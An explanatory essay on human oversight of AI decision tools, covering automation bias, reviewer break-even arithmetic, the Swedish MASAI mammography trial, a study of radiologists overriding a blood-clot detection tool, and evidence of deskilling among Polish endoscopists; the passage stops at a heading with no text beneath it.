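# Preserving human judgment when organisations adopt AI tools

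## What human oversight of an AI tool consists of

A person applies to a bank for a loan. Software uses her income, debts and payment history to produce a score, and recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the screen, perhaps opens the file, and signs. The bank will describe the decision as the officer's, but the accuracy of that description depends on what he adds. If he would have signed whatever the software recommended, he only recorded a decision made by the software.

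Human oversight consists of arrangements by which people monitor, question, correct or stop an automated system. Organisations that adopt AI tools in medicine, hiring, lending or public administration usually promise some form of it, and in some fields the law requires it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A signature alone does not meet that standard. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A common form of this is nominal review, in which a person signs off without the time, information, authority or motive to disagree.

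Arrangements differ in where they place the reviewer, the person who checks the tool's output. The loan officer is a human in the loop, because no decision takes effect until he approves it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and intervenes when something looks wrong. A bank would have this arrangement if its software granted small loans automatically while a manager monitored the refusal figures and could suspend the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) gives industrial robots as a typical case of on-the-loop supervision, and collision detection as a case where people react too slowly to take part.

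The phrase "in the loop" has several origins, which explains some of the confusion about what reviewers are for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. A loan officer may be doing all three at once without having been told which matters most.

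### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers developed the idea in flight-simulation studies in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and they tested professional pilots for it.

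*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment with a proper comparison group. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a false directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, even though the gauges or map in front of them showed that the directives were wrong.

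The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time on either measure. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not explain their behaviour very well, and the result suggests instead that they did not make the effort to look. It also counts against the easiest remedy, a warning that the tool makes mistakes, because these students had already had one.

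Professional pilots were no more resistant. In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

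The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine when one would accept the same advice from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. In one of their five studies, with 361 participants, some first made 15 forecasts themselves, saw 15 made by a statistical model, or did both, and were shown the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake.

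Later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, reported in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggest that people may choose a human forecaster for the better chance of an exceptionally good forecast, accepting a higher chance of a terrible one, rather than because they dislike algorithms as such. Dietvorst's thesis, also titled *Algorithm Aversion*, adds that people choose an imperfect algorithm far more readily if they may adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly matters. An employer could therefore have reason to give staff the last word simply to get them to use the tool, whether or not this helps catch errors.

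### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Both tendencies show up within a single decision, but Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already described what automation does to an operator over years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

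Operators need skill to take over a process, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people most readily recall what they use often. Someone who takes over in an emergency also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Emergencies also require more skill than usual because the process is behaving oddly.

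Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious basis for judging those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

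She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. She also saw that the first generation of monitors relied on skills from their earlier work as manual operators, which their successors would never have. This is now called deskilling, the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. Researchers have since tried to measure such losses directly, for instance among Polish endoscopists.

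A loan officer doesn't have to stabilise a plant within seconds and can reread a file, but the argument about practice still applies. Assessing thousands of applications unaided gives an officer something to compare the software's score with, which an officer who joined after the software arrived may lack.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight meant to reduce risk is effective if and only if the reviewer meets four conditions. The reviewer must have some action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to carry the action through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, built on this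 scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and collected cases in which oversight had failed.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work clearly lacks it, but an organisation can also take it away from people whose controls do work. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

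Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case, the system and the available interventions. Police and judges in the Basque Country use a scoring tool, the EPV-R, to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its output, so although they had the authority to disagree with it, they had no good basis for doing so. Some followed its recommendations without examining them.

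Self-control is the capacity to choose an action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's system, which did too little to keep her attentive. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that a more conscientious driver would also have struggled. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to job design, particularly a stimulating task and some autonomy.

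A reviewer lacks fitting intentions when they want something other than to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could override the tool to make outcomes worse. More often, the conflicting motive comes from the employer. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

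Sterz and colleagues treat all four conditions as matters of degree and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" open, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different oversight. This makes the scheme good for diagnosing why a review failed, but not for determining whether a reasonably well-equipped reviewer does more good than harm, which requires counting outcomes.

### The arithmetic of review

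A reviewer changes results in two ways. He corrects some of the tool's errors, and he wrongly changes some of its correct outputs. The catch rate is the share of errors that he corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that he spoils. So:

Gain = errors × catch rate − correct outputs × false override rate

Take 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 1%.

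| | Tool 95% right | Tool 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs by the tool | 950 | 990 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Net change in correct decisions | +10.5 | −5.9 |

The reviewer adds about 10 correct decisions with the weaker tool but removes about 6 with the better one. He is equally careful with both, but the better tool gives him fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to override by mistake. His review makes the results worse when the tool's error rate is below about 2.4%, which is his false override rate divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which he catches errors (0.01 ÷ 0.41).

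A rough comparison using Skitka's averages suggests that students added little as a check on the aid. Those who had it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, less than one event better than the 88 they would have got right by always obeying it. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, a catch rate of 47%, but went wrong on about 5 of the 88 on which it was right. Many of those 5 errors were probably slips rather than deliberate overrides. The aid was still worth having, since unaided students got only 83.68 events right.

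In some experiments, human involvement has also failed to improve an AI tool's accuracy or has reduced it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements and verdicts from a fictitious lie detector that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. Participants followed the more accurate version more often. However, they rejected verdicts more often when these were presented with high confidence, especially verdicts that someone had lied. Their involvement either worsened the detector's performance or left it no better. Loconte and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to chance level once people could overrule or adjust its judgments.

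The break-even calculation weights all errors equally, though they seldom do equal harm. If an error that slips through does ten times the harm of a needless override, the break-even error rate drops to about 0.25%, and the reviewer of the 99% tool is well worth having. If needless overrides do more harm, the break-even rate rises. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. In an example in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where a lookup takes 3 minutes and an escaped error takes up 10 hours, checking every line of a draft is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%.

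A more problematic assumption is that the catch rate stays the same as the tool improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If the catch rate for the 99% tool fell to 20%, the reviewer would remove about 8 correct decisions instead of 6.

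When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject a wrong output and still choose another wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Of those who rejected a wrong suggestion, only 28.9% reached the right answer. These were hard questions, and the rates would differ on routine work, but an organisation that records only how often its reviewers disagree with the tool will overestimate how many errors they correct.

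### Reasons other than accuracy

A negative result in this arithmetic counts against review only if the purpose of review is accuracy. Organisations also want a person involved who can explain the decision and be held accountable for it. Sterz and colleagues hold that three of the four conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, together make a person morally responsible. Without them, the officer named on the form can be blamed but could not have done otherwise. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had such a choice.

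Respect for the person affected is a separate reason for human oversight. The applicant whom the bank refused may want someone to hear her circumstances and give her reasons, even if she accepts that the software predicts defaults better than any officer. Her complaint is about how the bank treats her, so a lower error rate would not resolve it. Whether she has a right to a human decision is a further question, which drivers dismissed by Uber have taken to court. But an officer who signs every file in a few seconds neither hears her circumstances nor gives her reasons. A bank with a very accurate tool might serve her better by taking the officer off routine approvals and giving him the time and authority to deal with people who object.

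## How Swedish breast screening divides the work between radiologists and AI

Radiologists in Sweden have tried something close to taking people off routine cases to give them more time for the rest. In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If both see something suspicious, or if they disagree, a consensus or arbitration process usually settles the outcome, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* explains. This process, known as standard double reading, improves accuracy and limits how many healthy women the programme recalls for further tests. It also uses a lot of scarce specialist time, nearly all of it on women who don't have cancer.

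The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared double reading with an AI-supported procedure. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the procedure worked at four sites in southwest Sweden. Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed each mammogram in the AI-supported arm and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how much human attention the mammogram got.

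| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Marks on suspicious spots | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | None | None |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Available at the end of the reading | None |
| 10 (high) | Two | Available at the end of the reading | None |
| 10H (the highest 1%) | Two | Available at the end of the reading | Recall unless the finding is an obvious false positive |

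Readers could see the risk score from the start, in their worklist and on the image monitor. The marks, each with its own score, were hidden at first, and readers had instructions to switch them on only after examining the images themselves. A radiologist then either recalled the woman or recorded no suspicion of cancer. Difficult cases could go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed the images again and decided together. The software could neither recall a woman nor clear her, so at least one radiologist read every examination. Only the number of readers and the information they had while reading varied.

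Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias" in the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare among low scores should lead them to recall fewer healthy women, and knowing that it is common among high scores should help them overlook fewer cancers. The low scores are a worry because radiologists, like other people, tend to miss rare targets, as Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Under the MASAI procedure, only one radiologist reads a scan with a score of 3, so any cancer in it has to be found by someone who has already been told that cancer is unlikely.

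At the other end of the scale, the radiologists clearly kept their own judgment. The software put 655 examinations in 10H, its most urgent group, and the radiologists had instructions to recall all but the obvious false positives. They recalled only 38.9% and turned down about 400. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision, since otherwise false positives would rise.

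### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two arms and excluded 19 from the analysis. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each reading session to decide which arm to read. They unavoidably knew which arm they were reading, because only one showed a score on the screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
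|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported arm needed 44% fewer readings. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammograms, so the procedure could have cut readings by at most about half. The AI-supported arm also found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

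The trial's main outcome was interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) defines this as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) estimates that a reader could have spotted 20–30% of them on it. Interval cancers matter here because they reveal mistakes that neither the radiologists nor the software noticed at the time.

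MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method saves a lot of work. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. They observed 12% fewer (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported procedure narrowly passed.

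The 12% difference could easily be due to chance. The interval contains 1, meaning no difference, and the p-value is 0.41, so if the two procedures had the same true rate of interval cancer, about 41% of such trials would show a gap at least this large. The Lancet's press text, as ecancer reproduces it, nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction caused by the AI. It does the same with the counts of invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), large ones (38 against 48) and aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that radiologists did 44% less reading without a rise of a fifth or more in the cancers they missed.

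Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p=0.031), but it should be interpreted with care because the total number of cancers differs between the arms. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives 420 in the AI-supported arm and 355 in the standard arm. Randomisation should have given both arms roughly the same number, so most of the 65 extra are probably cancers found early that would not yet have come to light in the standard arm. Some of these would otherwise have appeared at the next screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them exposed her to unnecessary treatment.

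Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. The least aggressive grade of in situ cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless, was equally rare in both arms, with three cases each. There were 29 cases of the intermediate grade in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm, and they concede that some of this difference could be overdiagnosis. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because if the procedure mostly brings diagnosis forward, there should be fewer advanced cancers left to find.

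The advantage in detection also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. For the whole trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more as tests on recalled women confirmed its flags. Growing trust helps as long as the software is right, but the radiologists' feedback came from the women they recalled, so they would have learned much less about cancers to which the software gave low scores.

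The trial was limited to one country with a low recall rate, one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI product, and fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience of screen reading. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, though Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the population invited has an immigrant background. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, raises most of the same limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), and adds that long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness remain open questions.

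The researchers largely accept these points. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that programmes should introduce such tools cautiously and keep monitoring their performance in each region. She also called for studies of later screening rounds and of costs. Jessie Gommers said that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because the procedure still requires at least one to read every mammogram. That description of the procedure is accurate, but the trial had no arm in which the software worked alone, so it could not show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

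*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, software alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist plus software detected 1.04 times as many. Both results met that trial's test of non-inferiority. Radiologists also have to decide which suspicious images to disregard, and this was much of their contribution in MASAI. The software gave its highest score to 7.2% of the examinations it analysed, while the radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women in that arm.

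### Giving a person a tool and the final say

Most organisations that adopt an AI tool show its output to the person who already makes the decision, rather than reorganising the work around the tool as MASAI did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of them, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in all.

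The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the interface was the same for two tasks and the AI was 73% accurate on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that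 people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the tool.

Results also varied by task. Combinations performed worse when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as a loan officer or a radiologist does, and better when people created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks, based on only 34 comparisons, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference, which is discouraging given how much effort has gone into both.

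Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use these findings to criticise organisations that offer the phrase "human in the loop" as an assurance in itself. They are right that the phrase assures very little, but they go too far when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with the AI alone, and a team can fall further behind an improved tool while still doing better than it did before. People judging hotel reviews with the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone, but fourteen points higher than without it.

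There are other reasons not to treat the average as a general rule. Results varied greatly between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and the researchers chose the tasks. None of the experiments dates from after mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about people working with current language models. Only three divided the work between people and AI beforehand. They showed a small average gain (g = 0.22), but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether this arrangement helps. Vaccaro and colleagues thought it deserved more attention, and MASAI, which divides up readers' time in advance, now provides a large test of something similar. However, MASAI's comparison was with radiologists working without AI, and the meta-analysis also found that people with AI commonly did better than people alone.

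Later research on breast screening suggests that how the screening is set up can matter more than the reviewer's attitude. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, software replaced the first reader and a person read second. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers were more willing to overturn it if it came from the software, and they had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. But final accuracy was lower, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human first reader, because the software's threshold led it to flag too many healthy women. Changing the threshold might have improved accuracy more than making the second readers more sceptical.

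### Radiologists with a mistaken tool

A tool that helps on average may still do harm when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions, used for training, were correct, but the experimenters had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

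| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even veteran radiologists were wrong on more than half the cases with a false AI suggestion. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

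The right-hand column is the catch rate, and the false override rate is 100% minus the middle column. If these rates held across all 40 test mammograms, someone who always accepted the AI's suggestion would have classified 28 correctly, since the AI was wrong 30% of the time. The inexperienced readers would have done worse, with about 25 correct, and the five very experienced readers about the same, with between 28 and 29.

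These numbers don't apply directly to a clinic. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon be withdrawn, and ten correct suggestions in a row encouraged participants to trust the AI. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The experiment compared cases that had correct suggestions with cases that had wrong ones, rather than the same cases read with and without help, so some of the drop may have occurred because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

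*Automation bias in action*, a University of Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids several of these problems. The researchers recruited ten readers from England's national screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, while a camera tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. Where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also made slightly fewer fixations on those images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47.

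By contrast, when the tool had wrongly marked images of healthy women, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Most readers had misjudged these images unaided, and a mark with a low suspicion score may have reassured them. The tool's failures to mark cancers therefore did more harm than its false alarms. This was a pilot study in which the readers always assessed the images unaided first, and two thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with about six in a thousand in MASAI. However, the study used a real tool and errors it had actually made, not simulated ones.

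These findings are compatible with an overall benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which ones had cancer when they had AI support. If the tool is right much more often than wrong, radiologists can do better with it on average but still do badly on the cancers it misses, which leaves women with those cancers worse off than if their radiologists had worked without it.

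RSNA lists possible safeguards, including showing readers the tool's confidence and teaching them how it reaches its results. The meta-analysis gives little reason to expect much from displays of confidence or explanations. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. MASAI's readers examined the images before they saw the software's marks, but they already knew its risk score. Hiding the marks may have protected them from the kind of error seen in Nottingham, but the trial did not vary the order of work, so its results cannot show whether it did.

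### Overriding a blood-clot tool

The evidence that reviewers catch a tool's errors is better for another kind of scan. World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study in which radiologists rarely overrode an AI tool but were usually right when they did. The study, from the US hospital group Northwell Health, appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. It covered 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists in real-world*, reports that the tool, made by Aidoc, agreed with the radiologist on 97.8% of the scans. Thoracic radiologists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

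The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the counts.

| | Scans | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist did not | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| AI flagged nothing, radiologist found a clot | 540 | 485 | 55 |
| All disagreements | 715 | 635 | 80 |

The radiologists corrected about 635 errors and wrongly overrode about 80 correct outputs, a net gain of some 555 correct scans. Their false override rate was about 0.25%. Most of the gain came from clots that the tool had missed, which Respiratory Therapy puts at 483, or 15% of all confirmed cases. Untreated clots of this kind are often fatal, so these corrections matter far more than the 55 or so in the opposite direction. The result fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, since the people here were better than the tool.

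Expert verdicts on the disagreements varied somewhat. When the Northwell researchers presented the same 32,501 scans at a conference in 2024, they judged the tool right in 23% of disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. That is about twice the share in the published paper and would reduce the net gain to roughly 390 scans, which is still substantial.

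The catch rate is harder to determine because it depends on the total number of errors the tool made, and the reviewers examined only disagreements. If the radiologist and the tool both missed a clot, or both saw one that wasn't there, the scan counted as an agreement and nobody checked it again. There were about 31,800 agreements. If all were correct, the radiologists caught every error the tool made. If 1% were wrong, the tool made another 318 errors and the catch rate was about 67%. The net gain is the same either way, since the radiologist's review doesn't change an error that both make. But "right nearly nine times in ten" measures the accuracy of the overrides, and an organisation could achieve it with staff who overlook most of the tool's mistakes.

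The same gap probably affects the study's most impressive figure, a sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists working with the tool. The calculation does not seem to include clots that both the radiologist and the tool missed. About 3,200 patients had confirmed clots, so a miss rate of 0.8% is about 25, which matches the number of clots that the tool flagged and the radiologist wrongly dismissed.

A radiologist may also disagree with the tool without deliberately overriding it, because they didn't look at the alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans for the same condition at another US hospital system and measured how often each of 389 radiologists moved the cursor over the tool's alerts. The radiologists who did this least and those who did it most both agreed with 81% of the tool's positive flags, while those in between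 agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of disagreement, one from bypassing the tool and one from checking it closely.

Radiologists also overrode the tool less often over time, rejecting 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers say their data fit either explanation. Patient deaths did not noticeably change, but most scans show no clot, so a few more misses would be hard to detect in mortality across all patients. A manager who saw only the falling override rate could not tell whether review was improving or becoming a formality.

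Finding out what reviewers miss requires a way to check the cases where everyone agreed. In MASAI, interval cancers provided this check because they reached the cancer registry whether or not anyone had suspected them at screening. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute when checking for missed blood clots, because only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan went through the tool in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study had another within 30 days. A hospital could instead have specialists reread a random sample of scans on which everyone agreed, without seeing the original report or the tool's output. If the error rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about ten mistakes, enough for a first estimate of that rate.

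## Whether Polish endoscopists kept their skill after using AI

Rereading a sample of scans would show a hospital how good its radiologists are today, but their skill may change as they keep using the tool. Bainbridge expected operators to lose abilities they no longer practised. Colonoscopy offers a chance to check whether this happens in medicine, because many endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, have worked both with and without AI, and clinics already count what these doctors find.

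During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the lining.

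Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether it is a polyp. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer. The software also misses some polyps, and endoscopists can catch those only if they can find them unaided.

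### The fall in detection

Four Polish centres installed AI detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The examination date then determined whether the software was on or off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after installation. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while staff got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

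| | Before installation | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the fall was real and the patients were comparable, about six in every hundred patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk of cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

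The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that could be due to chance. The five women performed 27% of the later unaided examinations but account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

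### Other explanations for the fall

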